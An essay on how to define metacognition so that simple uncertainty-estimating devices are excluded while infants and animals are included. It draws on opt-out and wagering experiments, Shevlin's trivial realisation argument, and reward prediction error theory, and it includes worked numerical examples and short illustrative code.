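# Criteria for Metacognition: Too Easy to Build or Too Strict for Infants and Animals

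## Metacognition, tests of uncertainty and the triviality objection

Metacognition is the monitoring or control of one's own cognitive processes. For example, a student uses metacognition when she closes a textbook because she feels she has learned the chapter. *Metacognition* (Fleming, Dolan and Frith, 2012) gives the example of having a word on the tip of the tongue, as when someone cannot recall Elton John's real name but feels sure of knowing it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Joseph Hart showed experimentally in 1965 that people can use such feelings of knowing to judge what they will remember. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s.

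Unlike Hart's subjects, monkeys, dolphins, rats and infants cannot talk, so over the past three decades researchers have tested them for metacognition by watching whether they avoid questions they would get wrong. But it is very easy to build a device that passes such a test by estimating its own chance of being right and acting on the estimate, and hardly anyone would credit that device with self-awareness. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what more, if anything, metacognition requires.

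### The object level and the meta level

Much of the field follows *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising a list of words, and the meta level holds a model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta level and updates the model, while control carries information down to start, continue or stop an activity at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control returns no information about the object level, so the meta level also needs monitoring as a separate component.

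The relation between the levels is one-way, because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department heads who tell each other about their departments also exchange information, but neither is at a meta level relative to the other.

A student preparing for an exam illustrates the loop. She sets a standard of mastery, studies an item, judges how well she has learned it, and then either keeps studying it or moves to the next. Her judgement can be badly wrong. In one experiment, Nelson and a colleague told participants to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but the participants later recalled only 49 per cent of the items.

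Nelson and Narens took people's reports about themselves as their main evidence of monitoring, but their definitions of the two levels mention neither reports nor consciousness. Their requirement of a model comes from Conant and Ashby, who argued in 1970 that any system needs one to steer a changing process towards a goal. The requirement therefore does little to distinguish minds from other systems that do this.

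The prefix "meta" adds another difficulty because it can mean either that one process is above another and regulates it, or that it is about another and represents it, as a grammar book describes a language. A process can do one without the other. Nelson and Narens imagine a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no control over it, and a regulator might adjust a process without representing it as thinking.

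Appeals to Greek have not helped to define metacognition. The philosopher Joëlle Proust points out in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019) that the prefix "meta" meant "after", "over", "above" or "between", and never "about", which is how the Open Encyclopedia translates it. Her more serious objection is that defining metacognition as second-order settles a question that should be left to research. The same objection applies to defining it as regulation, which settles the question in the animals' favour.

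### Three tests that need no words

In the opt-out test, a subject can decline a trial and take a small, certain reward instead of risking a wrong answer. Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal gave this test to rats in 2007, and Crystal describes the procedure in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (2019). A rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds, then poked its nose into one of two lit openings. One opening led to the test, in which the rat pressed one of two levers to classify the noise as short or long. It got six food pellets for a correct press and nothing for a wrong one. The other opening cancelled the test and gave the rat three pellets. On some trials only the opening to the test lit up, so the rat had to take the test.

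Noises near the middle of the range are harder. The rats declined more often as difficulty increased. Their accuracy also fell, and it fell further on forced trials than on trials they had chosen to take. Robert Hampton had reported the same two results in 2001 in monkeys who had to remember a picture, with longer delays making the task harder.

The gap in accuracy is stronger evidence than the rise in declined trials. A rat might decline hard noises merely because it has learned that noises of a certain length go badly. But if it declined them at a fixed rate, regardless of what happened on the particular trial, it would be no more accurate on the hard noises it accepted than on the ones it had to take. Higher accuracy on chosen trials of the same length suggests that the rat was declining the trials on which it had misheard.

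Other versions offer the option to decline alongside the answers. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes a dolphin called Natua, who chose between one lever for a low sound, another for a high sound and a third for an easier trial. Natua learned to use the third lever only on difficult trials. An animal may choose the third lever simply because neither answer attracts it strongly.

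A wager avoids that problem because the subject bets only after it has answered. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which rhesus monkeys saw six pictures, tried to pick out the one familiar picture from a set of nine, and then touched one of two icons. The risky icon gave a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing if it had been wrong. The safe icon gave a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

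The tubes task is an information-seeking test that Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, trace to Call and Carpenter. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, either in full view or behind a screen, and the subject can bend down and look through the tubes before picking one. Chimpanzees and two-and-a-half-year-old children both looked more often when they had not seen the hiding. Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, doubt that this requires metacognition. Ignorance might lead directly to searching and knowledge to choosing, in which case knowing that one does not know would add nothing.

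Children too young to discuss their own minds pass tests of this kind. Three-year-olds do better on memory trials they accept than on those they skip, and 20-month-olds turn to a parent for help when they cannot remember where a toy is. Subias and colleagues find a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes, while it remains unclear whether capuchin monkeys can. They add that every test has alternative explanations that don't involve metacognition.

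### A threshold of 0.6

What the opt-out test asks of a subject is easiest to see with numbers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost 1 point, and opting out earn 0.2. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, then answering is worth, on average,

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

The subject should answer when the expected value of answering, 2*p* − 1, exceeds the sure 0.2, that is, when *p* exceeds 0.6. At *p* = 0.7 the expected value is 0.4, so the subject should answer. At *p* = 0.55 it is only 0.1, so the subject should take the sure 0.2.

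With a gain *g*, a loss *l* and a sure reward *s*, the threshold is (*s* + *l*)/(*g* + *l*). For Foote and Crystal's rats it is 3/6, or 0.5, which is the accuracy of blind guessing between two levers. A rat that declined the test therefore earned the same on average as a rat that guessed, but was certain to get its pellets. Presumably the rats' choices reflect some preference for certainty as well as sensitivity to difficulty.

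Engineers have used the same rule for decades. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses Chow's 1970 version, for classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining, the classifier should answer only when one label has a probability above 1 − *c*. Setting *c* at 0.4 gives a threshold of 0.6 again, because these are the example's payoffs on another scale. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes test instructions that tell language models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident, since a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.6 the penalty is 1.5 points, which matches the example again if opting out is scored as zero.

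A program that obeys the rule can be very short. Suppose it has the rats' task. It measures each noise with some error and guesses "long" if the reading is above 4 seconds and "short" if it is below. From a period of practice it has kept a tally of how often its guesses came out right at each distance from the 4-second boundary. The rest is this:

```
p = right[distance] / tried[distance]
if p > 0.6:
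    answer(guess)
else:
    opt_out()
```

The program produces both results that researchers look for in animals. Suppose the measuring error follows a bell curve, and half the noises are easy, lying two standard deviations of that error from the boundary, while the other half are hard, lying half a standard deviation from it. Once the tallies have settled, *p* falls below 0.6 for readings within about 0.29 standard deviations of the boundary, and the program declines those trials. It declines about 3 per cent of the easy noises and 20 per cent of the hard ones. Its accuracy on easy noises is 99 per cent when it can decline a trial and 98 per cent when it cannot. On hard noises the figures are 73 and 69 per cent, so the gap widens with difficulty, as it did in the rats.

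The task doesn't even require an estimate of *p*. Chow's rule depends only on whether the probability is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection* notes, and a single yes-or-no signal can convey that.

### The triviality objection

The triviality objection is that uncertainty estimation is too easy to build to count as self-awareness. If passing the opt-out test showed that a rat was aware of its own mind, it would show the same of the program above. Almost nobody believes the program is aware of its own mind, so passing the test cannot be enough to show that the rat is. The journalist Sharon Begley reports an early version of the objection in *know thyself man rat or bot*. Some people responded to the rat study by saying that one could wire up a simple, unconscious circuit to do the same thing. The IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in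 2011 did something similar, attaching a confidence rating to each answer and using the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer.

Perner and Dienes raise a similar objection using the control of movement. When a person reaches for an object, the brain predicts where the hand should be at each moment, compares the prediction with what the senses report and corrects the error. One process therefore monitors and controls another. If that is enough for metacognition, nearly all behaviour is metacognitive, which they call "pan-metacognition". Langland-Hassan, in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, makes the same point using fly-swatting and jump-roping as examples. Shea, Boldt and colleagues, in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, warn that a broad reading of "cognition about cognition" includes every type of cognitive control.

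One can fairly reply that reaching and fly-swatting don't count as metacognition, because metacognition concerns cognitive processes, which aim at getting information right, and moving a hand aims at something else. But this reply doesn't exclude the program, whose sole purpose is to classify noises correctly.

How much the program proves depends on whether the claim is that a system estimates uncertainty, has metacognition, or is self-aware. The objection is much less precise when it conflates these claims.

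The program clearly estimates uncertainty, but it is less clear what the estimate is about. Its tally records its own past successes. A different program could make exactly the same choices by applying Chow's rule to the probability that the noise was long, which is a first-order estimate, about the world rather than the program. Watson (2024), in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, finds the same ambiguity in a simulation of evolving agents, which attempt a task when their estimated chance of success, multiplied by the reward, exceeds a sure payoff. Watson notes that the results would probably be the same if the agents estimated the size of the reward instead, "but this would be less clearly metacognition". A subject's choices alone therefore don't show whether it has estimated anything about itself.

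Whether the program has metacognition depends on what "meta" means. If it means regulation from above, there is a modest case that the program has metacognition, because one part guesses, another tracks how the guessing goes, and a threshold determines whether the guess is output. If "meta" means "about", the question is whether a column of tallies represents the guessing as a cognitive process.

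Research on AI mostly uses "metacognition" in the generous sense. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, use it to mean a system's ability to assess the reliability of its own decisions and to regulate them. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) treats the use of internal confidence to guide decisions as a hallmark of metacognition, and reports that strengthening or suppressing language models' confidence signals changed how often they declined to answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) finds that most of the models it tested make some use of such a signal. These findings concern monitoring and control and do not depend on any claim about self-awareness, which *AI Awareness* (2025) treats as related to metacognition but distinct from it.

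Metacognition implies self-awareness only if whoever monitors their own cognition is also aware of doing so, and human evidence gives reason to doubt this. Fleming and colleagues note that people adjust their behaviour after errors they do not report noticing, so a person can monitor their own cognition without being aware of it. They therefore distinguish three dimensions: whether a behaviour depends on another behaviour, whether it draws on a representation of one's own cognition, and whether the information is available for report.

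The triviality objection is therefore strongest against those who infer self-awareness from passing the test alone. Crystal once did, telling Begley that "rats can reflect on their internal mental states". By 2019 Crystal had become much more cautious, largely because a simple model of competing response tendencies produces both of the classic results without any knowledge of its own ignorance. The objection has little force against someone who grants the program minimal metacognition but denies it self-awareness. Those who want metacognition to mean more usually add a condition that the program fails. They must then make sure that the condition does not also exclude infants, animals and adults who monitor themselves without noticing.

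## The structure of the dilemma

Three sets are enough to state exactly what an added condition must do. Let *C* be everything that a proposed criterion admits as metacognitive. Let *T* be the simple systems, meaning devices that someone can build with little effort and that have few or none of the other capacities of a mind. Let *P* be the protected cases: infants, animals and adults who monitor themselves without noticing. The criterion succeeds only if

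*C* ∩ *T* = ∅ and *P* ⊆ *C*.

In words, it must admit nothing in *T* and everything in *P*.

If metacognition requires only that a system estimate its own chance of being right and act on the estimate, the noise-classifying program qualifies, so the criterion is too permissive. If it requires a system to think about its own mind using concepts such as belief, the program no longer qualifies, but rats and 20-month-olds probably don't either, so the criterion is too strict. Langland-Hassan takes both worries seriously. The dilemma generalises them into the claim that every criterion is either too permissive or too strict.

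According to the dilemma, any criterion for metacognition either lets in simple systems or excludes infants and animals. This is a generalization from the criteria proposed so far. It can't be proved just from the requirements to exclude simple systems and include infants and animals, because a bare list of the cases to include would meet both, provided none of them is also a simple system. Such a list is useless as a criterion because it doesn't explain why anything is on it. A defender of the dilemma therefore has to argue that no informative criterion works, and the evidence is that those tried so far have failed. A new one might still succeed, unless the earlier ones all failed for the same reason.

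Functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, faces an older dilemma with the same structure. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block considers a toy definition of pain as a state that is caused by skin damage and causes both a cry of "ouch" and a second state, which wrinkles the brow. A machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two such states would be easy to build and would meet the definition, but it would feel no pain. Block calls this fault liberalism. Tying the definition more closely to human psychology excludes the machine but also excludes creatures whose minds work differently from ours, a fault Block calls chauvinism. Block argues that no version of functionalism avoids both faults.

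Such failures may all stem from the level of detail in a definition. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, points out that very simple robots will be conscious if any broadcasting network is enough, but no other animal will qualify if the network must serve everything the human one does. *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem* (2021) describes this as a general difficulty for theories of consciousness, because no animal or machine is likely to share the human design exactly.

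As a description of metacognition gets more detailed, fewer systems fit it. A workable level of detail would exclude every simple system but still include the infants and animals that the criterion is meant to cover. Such a level may or may not exist, so each criterion has to be checked separately.

### When a device and an infant match

The dilemma has a stronger form that doesn't depend on how many proposals have failed. Suppose a criterion depends only on a list of features, and some simple system has exactly the same features on that list as some infant. The criterion can't distinguish the two, so it must either admit the simple system or exclude the infant, which is a protected case.

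The same is true of every other criterion that uses only those features, however it combines or weights them. For example, three yes-or-no features allow 2³ = 8 profiles, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible criteria, each admitting a different set of profiles. If one device and one infant share a profile, all 256 criteria fail because each must admit both or exclude both.

This argument is a proof, but only if the match exists, as it does for some short lists. The program produces both of the classic opt-out results, so those results alone can't distinguish it from Foote and Crystal's rats. But a rat also finds its way around, avoids food that once made it ill, and learned the task. Adding any of these to the list breaks the match with this particular program, although someone could then build a slightly better one.

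A mathematical result suggests that, in a sense, someone could keep doing this forever. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, use it in what they call the unfolding argument. A recurrent network has loops that can feed its activity back into it, while a feedforward network has none. Both kinds can approximate any function from inputs to outputs as closely as one likes. For every recurrent network there is therefore a feedforward one that behaves the same way in every experiment. Doerig and colleagues conclude that no experiment could support a theory in which the loops themselves determine whether a system is conscious.

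If an infant's responses are a function of what has happened to it, the same result implies that some device could match all of the infant's behaviour, but not that the device would be simple. The crudest such device is a table that lists a response to every possible history of inputs. Even if the infant received only one of ten possible inputs each second, a table covering one minute would need 10⁶⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Cleverer designs would be far smaller, but it hasn't been shown that they would be small enough to belong in *T*. So a simple system can match an infant on a few test results, but it is only an assumption that one could match all of the infant's behaviour.

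The list of criteria could also include internal features, such as whether one process represents another. The program's internal features are known because somebody wrote it, but the infant's are mostly in dispute. Saying that the two match internally is therefore as much an assumption as saying that they differ.

The unfolding argument relies on the possibility that two systems behave identically but differ inside. I think it is a weaker objection to resolving this dispute than it is to theories of consciousness. Whether one process monitors another depends on how the system works, and researchers can investigate that by recording the processes and interfering with them, as they have with the confidence signals of language models.

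### The trivial realisation argument

The philosopher Henry Shevlin has worked out the charge of permissiveness in detail for theories of consciousness. *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* concerns theories that identify consciousness with some kind of information processing. The argument has three premises:

1. According to some theory, any system that implements a mechanism M has conscious states.
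2. Someone could build or design a simple system S that implements M.
3. S is not conscious.

It follows that M is not sufficient for consciousness and that the theory is false.

Shevlin asks what a theorist should say if such a system turned up, without trying to establish the second premise for every theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has already described one for integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by a quantity called phi. He showed that a large grid of elementary logic gates could have an arbitrarily high phi.

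Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) give more examples in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. If feedback between neurons is enough for consciousness, two neurons connected to each other are conscious. If firing in synchrony is enough, three neurons are conscious. A network in which neurons compete until one wins needs seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one that controls vigilance.

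Their most elaborate network has nine neurons and meets a published standard of complexity, which requires a tightly connected cluster with many possible internal states. The neurons form three groups of three, with only weak links between groups. Each group settles on a shared state by majority vote, one binary digit at a time. The first digit takes 100 milliseconds, and each later digit takes half as long as the one before. The total always stays below 200 milliseconds, so a group can settle any number of digits within that time.

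Herzog and colleagues also consider other requirements for consciousness that a theorist might add. Adding attention takes only one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Requiring more neurons doesn't solve the problem, because a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. They conclude that such features may be necessary for consciousness but that something is still missing. They think the argument also applies to theories that require metarepresentation, though they build no network for that case.

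Doerig and colleagues raise the objection that criteria can be too strict. They ask whether a theory can avoid counting small networks as conscious and also say which systems other than awake humans are conscious, and they suspect that some theories cannot do both. Their example is higher-order thought theory, on which a state is conscious when the system has a thought about it. If any two-stage computation counts as such a thought, small networks have them. If only a process in the human brain counts, the theory does not determine whether anything else is conscious.

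In *Higher-order theories do just fine*, Michel and Lau reply that a reading between these is possible. On their version, the higher-order mechanism must distinguish sensory activity from activity the brain produces itself, and signal from noise. It must also send the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. A few connected nodes can't do that, but the requirement isn't defined in terms of human anatomy. It remains unclear whether every protected case would meet it, and Michel and Lau don't try to show that infants would.

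### Three replies and an alternative

Shevlin describes three ways to answer the trivial realisation argument, and they work differently for metacognition.

A theorist can accept that the simple system is conscious, as Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, did in response to Aaronson. Shevlin thinks this is a problem because people who learn that something is conscious tend to give it some moral status. This view also conflicts with what nearly everyone believes about simple robots, and one purpose of a theory of consciousness is to make sense of such beliefs.

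Metacognition in a simple machine seems much easier to accept. Shevlin grants that many people might agree that a simple robot has attention, learning or memory. If a factory machine logs its error rate and calls an operator when the rate rises, we can say that it monitors its own performance without committing ourselves to treating it kindly. "Metacognition" is also a technical term, so attributing it to a machine contradicts few common beliefs.

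Herzog and colleagues ask whether two conscious networks of three neurons would become one consciousness or remain two if they were joined. This difficulty also does not arise for metacognition. Connecting two machines that log their errors gives two monitors, or three if something monitors the pair.

If a program with only a tally and a threshold counts as metacognitive, discovering metacognition in an animal becomes less interesting. Researchers who found it in rats would learn little about what else rats can do. To show more, for instance that rats are aware of their own minds, they would need a stricter criterion, which infants and animals might not meet.

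Alternatively, the theorist can deny that the device implements the mechanism. Shevlin imagines a computer with a camera, a unit that processes the images, and a monitor that records which state the processing unit is in. A higher-order thought theorist can reply that these records aren't thoughts, and that the states they describe aren't mental. Similarly, someone could say that the program has no metacognition because sorting noises into "long" and "short" by a number isn't cognition, so the tally isn't about any cognition.

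This reply moves the dispute from the word "metacognition" to the word "cognition". Shevlin warns that an engineer who learns what makes a state mental might build that in too and still have a very simple system. The reply is also hard to reconcile with crediting simple systems with memory and attention. If a simple robot can remember, it has at least one cognitive process, which a second process could monitor.

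The remaining reply is to limit the theory to humans. Shevlin objects that the theory must then leave out something besides M that makes humans conscious. This reply is worse for a criterion of metacognition, because a criterion limited to humans can't be applied to the animals it is supposed to include.

Researchers could more easily defend a narrower use of the opt-out test, as evidence about animals, without claiming that anything that passes it has metacognition. A test can be informative about rats and monkeys, whose brains have much in common with ours, even if it is uninformative about a device built to pass it. But this defense doesn't settle what the test is evidence of.

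Shevlin suggests a "whole system" approach, which would attribute consciousness on the basis of broad capacities such as general intelligence. Simple robots lack these capacities, so they would not count as conscious. *General intelligence* develops the idea into a rough guide to which artificial systems might be conscious, and defines general intelligence as a capacity for robust, flexible and integrated thought and behaviour. *Google could build a conscious AI in three months* objects that nothing about consciousness clearly requires intelligence or flexibility. Consciousness and these traits may have evolved together in animals without having to occur together in machines.

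A whole-system criterion might show that a rat has a mind and the program does not, but it can't identify which of the rat's processes are metacognitive. A rat that declines hard noises because it is monitoring its memory has the same general intelligence as one that declines them out of habit. Shevlin admits that the approach also doesn't explain why some of a person's states are conscious and others aren't. General intelligence could be at most one of several conditions for metacognition.

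### Does simplicity disqualify anything?

"Simple" can mean that a system has few parts, that it is easy to build, or that it lacks most of the capacities of a mind. Systems often have one of these properties without the others. Aaronson's grid is easy to describe but can have any number of gates. Doerig and colleagues note that a network of millions of neurons behaves like a single neuron if all the neurons do the same thing. The nematode worm *C. elegans* is simple by the first measure, with only 302 neurons, but it is an animal, and Birch reports that it learns to avoid harmful things.

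Being easy to build is a poor reason to deny that something has an ability. A paper aeroplane flies even though a child can fold one in a minute. Herzog and colleagues give the example of a pocket calculator, which finds the square root of 2 better than most people do. Nobody denies that it calculates just because calculators are easy to make. How easy something is to build also depends on what engineers know. If someone discovered exactly how infants monitor their memory and published instructions for a device that does the same, infants would still monitor their memory.

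Ease of construction can still be indirect evidence that a program lacks metacognition. Someone who writes a program in an afternoon has probably not given it beliefs, goals or a point of view, and metacognition may require one of these. If it does, the missing capacity disqualifies the program, and the objector should say which capacity that is and why metacognition needs it. Without that explanation, the third premise of the trivial realisation argument, adapted to metacognition, only describes people's impressions of the program.

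### Who belongs among the protected cases?

The choice of protected cases also needs a defence. Birch describes a circularity in the search for animal consciousness. To find out which parts of the human broadcasting network are indispensable, researchers would already need to know which animals and brain-damaged people are conscious, which is what they wanted to learn from the theory. The same problem arises for metacognition if infants belong in *P* because they pass tests of metacognition, since nobody can then use *P* to evaluate those tests.

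Some protected cases have better support than others. Adults who correct errors without noticing them belong to a species that certainly has metacognition, though it doesn't follow that every correction is an instance of it. Infants will grow into such adults, but that doesn't show that they have metacognition now, just as the fact that they will learn algebra doesn't show that they can do it now. The case for animals depends more on the disputed tests. Someone who thinks that metacognition requires concepts of mental states can therefore decline to treat infants and animals as protected cases. The objection that this requirement is too strict then fails, so the dilemma arises only for people who accept both *T* and *P*.

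Public opinion is unlikely to settle what belongs in either set. In *Consciousness, machines, and moral status*, Shevlin expects public attitudes, more than science, to decide whether people regard machines as conscious. Even if that is right about consciousness, few people have a firm opinion about whether rats monitor their memory.

de Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, proposes giving up the demand for a single line. Theorists would describe a mechanism at several levels of detail and treat each description as a marker that raises the probability of consciousness by some amount. Applied to metacognition, this would replace the verdict "in *C*" or "not in *C*" with a degree of confidence. A criterion could then do well by making metacognition likely in infants and unlikely in simple devices.

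A weaker form of the matching argument still holds. Suppose an infant and a device show the same markers, and that together these multiply the odds of metacognition by five. If the infant's probability was 50 per cent beforehand, it rises to about 83 per cent. If the device's was 1 per cent, it rises to only about 5 per cent. This difference comes entirely from the starting probabilities, so anyone who relies on it still has to explain why the infant's should be higher.

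## Requiring a representation of one's own states

A stricter criterion requires a system to represent some property of its own cognitive process, such as how reliable the process is, and to use that representation for control. The system doesn't need the concept of a mind. Shea and colleagues define metacognition this way to avoid the broad definition, which would include all cognitive control.

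The narrow definition excludes many cases of control. Someone who ignores the radio to finish a letter is controlling her attention, but she can do so just by representing the letter and the goal of finishing it. But if she is about to press two buttons at once and hesitates because the movements conflict, her hesitation depends on a representation of her own processing, namely that it has activated two incompatible actions. This counts as metacognition even if she isn't aware of the conflict.

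Most of the cases that a criterion for metacognition shouldn't exclude seem to meet this requirement. Shea and colleagues mention adults who adjust to errors they haven't noticed, and a neurological patient whose behaviour adapted to the difficulty of a task although she felt no mental effort. They also think many animals qualify. In some experiments, the animals' choices followed signals in particular brain regions more closely than they followed the stimulus.

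The definition also admits the noise-classifying program, whose tally looks like a representation of its own reliability. It excludes the version that makes the same choices using only the probability that the noise was long, although that version is just as easy to write.

To show that the tally represents the program's reliability, a defender of the definition must explain when one state represents something about another.

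### A prediction error of 0.4

A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that the brain signal for this error is about another representation, even in animals that have no concept of representation.

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found this signal in the dopamine neurons of monkeys that had learned to expect a reward, such as a squirt of juice, about a second after a cue. When the reward came without the cue, the neurons fired more. When it came after the cue, they fired at the cue and did not respond to the reward. When the cue appeared but no reward followed, their firing dropped when the reward was due. The neurons were therefore responding to the difference between the actual reward and the predicted one.

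A standard learning rule describes how such a signal improves predictions. If *V* is the predicted reward, *r* the actual reward and *α* a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

error = *r* − *V*

new *V* = *V* + *α* × error.

*Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* applies this rule to an experiment in which juice counts as a reward of 1 and tasteless saliva as 0. If the prediction is 0.6 and the learning rate is 0.1, juice produces an error of 0.4 and raises the prediction to 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64. Saliva produces an error of −0.6 and lowers the prediction to 0.54.

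In Shea's test for metarepresentation, a signal passes if its correctness condition, meaning what has to be true for it to be correct, involves the content of another representation. "This forecast was four degrees too low" passes because it is true only if the forecast gave a particular temperature. "This weather forecast is in small print" is also about a forecast, but it fails because it would be just as true if the forecast had predicted snow. The error signal of 0.4 passes because it is correct only if the prediction fell short of the reward by 0.4. Shea thinks the signal is also partly an instruction to revise the prediction in proportion to the error.

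If the argument works, it covers a great many animals. Researchers have found reward prediction errors in humans, other primates, rodents and perhaps insects.

A single error is weak evidence of how good the prediction was. Suppose juice comes at random on 60 per cent of trials. A prediction of 0.6 is then exactly right on average, but every trial produces an error of either 0.4 or −0.6. These errors average out to zero (0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6), so the prediction stays about the same in the long run. This is compatible with Shea's account, in which the signal's content is only that the prediction differs from the current feedback by a certain amount.

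Shea and colleagues make the stronger claim that prediction errors can represent how reliable the stored value is. Representing reliability, however, seems to require a summary of many errors, such as a running average of their size. The difference between a single error and reliability matters because their definition requires a representation of a property of a cognitive *process*. It is less clear that a single mismatch between predicted and delivered juice is such a property, though reliability clearly is.

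### Is the error about the prediction or the reward?

A sceptic can interpret the signal as representing only that the juice was 0.4 better than usual. The stored value is in effect a weighted average of past rewards, so subtracting it from the new reward just compares that reward with earlier ones. On this reading, the animal represents nothing about its own predictions.

The two readings give different results when the stored value is wrong. Suppose the reward has averaged 0.5, but the stored value is 0.9, perhaps because an experimenter has interfered with it. The animal then gets a reward of 0.7, which is 0.2 better than usual but 0.2 worse than predicted. The rule gives an error of −0.2 and lowers the prediction to 0.88, closer to the true average. A signal that compared the reward with the usual one would have raised the prediction to 0.92, further from the average. The signal corrects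 the prediction because it depends on what the animal predicted, even when that differs from what the animal usually gets.

*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) defends Shea's conclusion on similar grounds. It relies on teleosemantics, a theory on which a signal's content depends on the functions of its sender and receiver. Some process of selection has shaped the two to bring about an effect together, and the signal represents the condition that explains why the receiver succeeds by acting on the signal. Here the receiver's function is to revise a prediction. It succeeds when the signal matches the amount by which the prediction was off, so the signal represents that amount.

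Pain and Mann extend the argument to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and passes on only the errors. If the theory is true, which they do not regard as settled, metarepresentations occur at every level of the brain, wherever the brain compares a prediction with its input. They also consider the worry that a representation of a prediction can't come before the prediction. They answer that error signals keep a representation accurate but don't give it its content.

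In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor denies that error signals represent anything. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and a desire is supposed to get the world to fit it. An error signal has neither function, because it only registers a mismatch between a prediction and the input. Figdor calls it an evaluation, which can exaggerate or understate the mismatch, and argues that such errors differ from falsehood because they have a degree and a direction.

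This objection seems to apply more to the wording of the narrow definition than to the idea behind it. If the true mismatch is 0.4 and the signal is 0.7, Figdor considers the signal exaggerated, while Shea considers it incorrect. It is still natural to say that a thermometer represents the temperature when it reads two degrees too high. Anyone who prefers Figdor's vocabulary could change the definition to require that the system either represent or evaluate its own process.

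### Two lines of code

A program that has this signal is even shorter than the one that sorts noises:

```
error = reward - value
value = value + 0.1 * error
```

Under teleosemantics, `error` can represent something even though the program has no evolutionary history. Pain and Mann allow that a part can get its function from natural selection, reinforcement or explicit design, and the programmer designed the first line to correct the second.

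A programmer can also write the rule this way:

```
value = 0.9 * value + 0.1 * reward
```

With a prediction of 0.6 and a reward of 1, the one-line version also gives 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64, and the two versions agree on every trial. But the one-line version never subtracts the prediction from the reward, so it contains nothing that could represent the error, and rewriting the formula has removed a metarepresentation.

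How someone arranges a sum can matter in a larger system, though it seems odd for metacognition to depend on it. Besides correcting the prediction, a separate error signal can, for example, draw attention to a surprising event or speed up learning when errors are frequent. Researchers can also look for this signal. Schultz's recordings are evidence that monkeys' brains calculate the difference, and not just the revised prediction.

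The definition therefore gives researchers a real question about how a system works, but simple systems can still meet it. Shea and colleagues more or less accept this, since they call the implicit metacognition they attribute to animals "undemanding" and say that simple reinforcement learning could produce it.

### Combining sight and touch

The definition is harder to apply when a system's uncertainty is part of its estimate. Suppose someone judges the width of a block by looking at it and feeling it. Her visual estimate is 10 centimetres and her estimate from touch is 14. Both are noisy. If she made each estimate many times, the visual ones would have a variance of 1 and those from touch a variance of 4. The best way to combine the two is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance:

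weight of sight = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

weight of touch = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

combined estimate = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8

combined variance = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The combined estimate is more precise than either alone. If the light faded until the visual estimate had a variance of 16, the weights would swap and the combined estimate would be 13.2. Experiments show that people combine their senses in almost exactly this way.

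Shea and colleagues treat such cases as metacognition. In their example, the average firing rate of a group of neurons in the visual cortex represents the length of a line. The variance of the firing rate across the group shows how closely the neurons agree, so it carries information about how reliable the length estimate is. If the brain uses that information to control how much weight the estimate gets, they count the information as a metacognitive representation.

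Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, takes the opposite view, and even presents combining the senses as something that nobody would call metacognitive. Nagel points to research suggesting that the brain doesn't need a self-monitoring part to read off how noisy each sense is and set the weights. When vision gets noisier, a wider spread of neurons responds to what the person sees, which automatically reduces vision's contribution to the result. Feelings of certainty don't cause this shift towards touch either. A person may notice that things have become harder to see, but that feeling only accompanies the shift.

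Two bell curves illustrate how this could work, one centred on 10 with a variance of 1 and the other centred on 14 with a variance of 4. Multiplying their heights at every possible width gives a new bell curve, centred on 10.8 with a variance of 0.8. These are the same numbers as before, but they were reached without measuring a variance or calculating a weight, because the wider curve is flatter and so has less influence on the product.

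If the brain does something like this, Nagel's verdict seems right even under the narrow definition. That definition requires a representation of reliability, and in this procedure the variance is only a feature of a representation of the block. No part of the system responds to the variance separately. It is also natural to read the curve as being about the world, representing the block as probably between 9 and 12 centimetres wide. If the brain instead stored the variance and used it to set weights, Shea and colleagues would have the better case.

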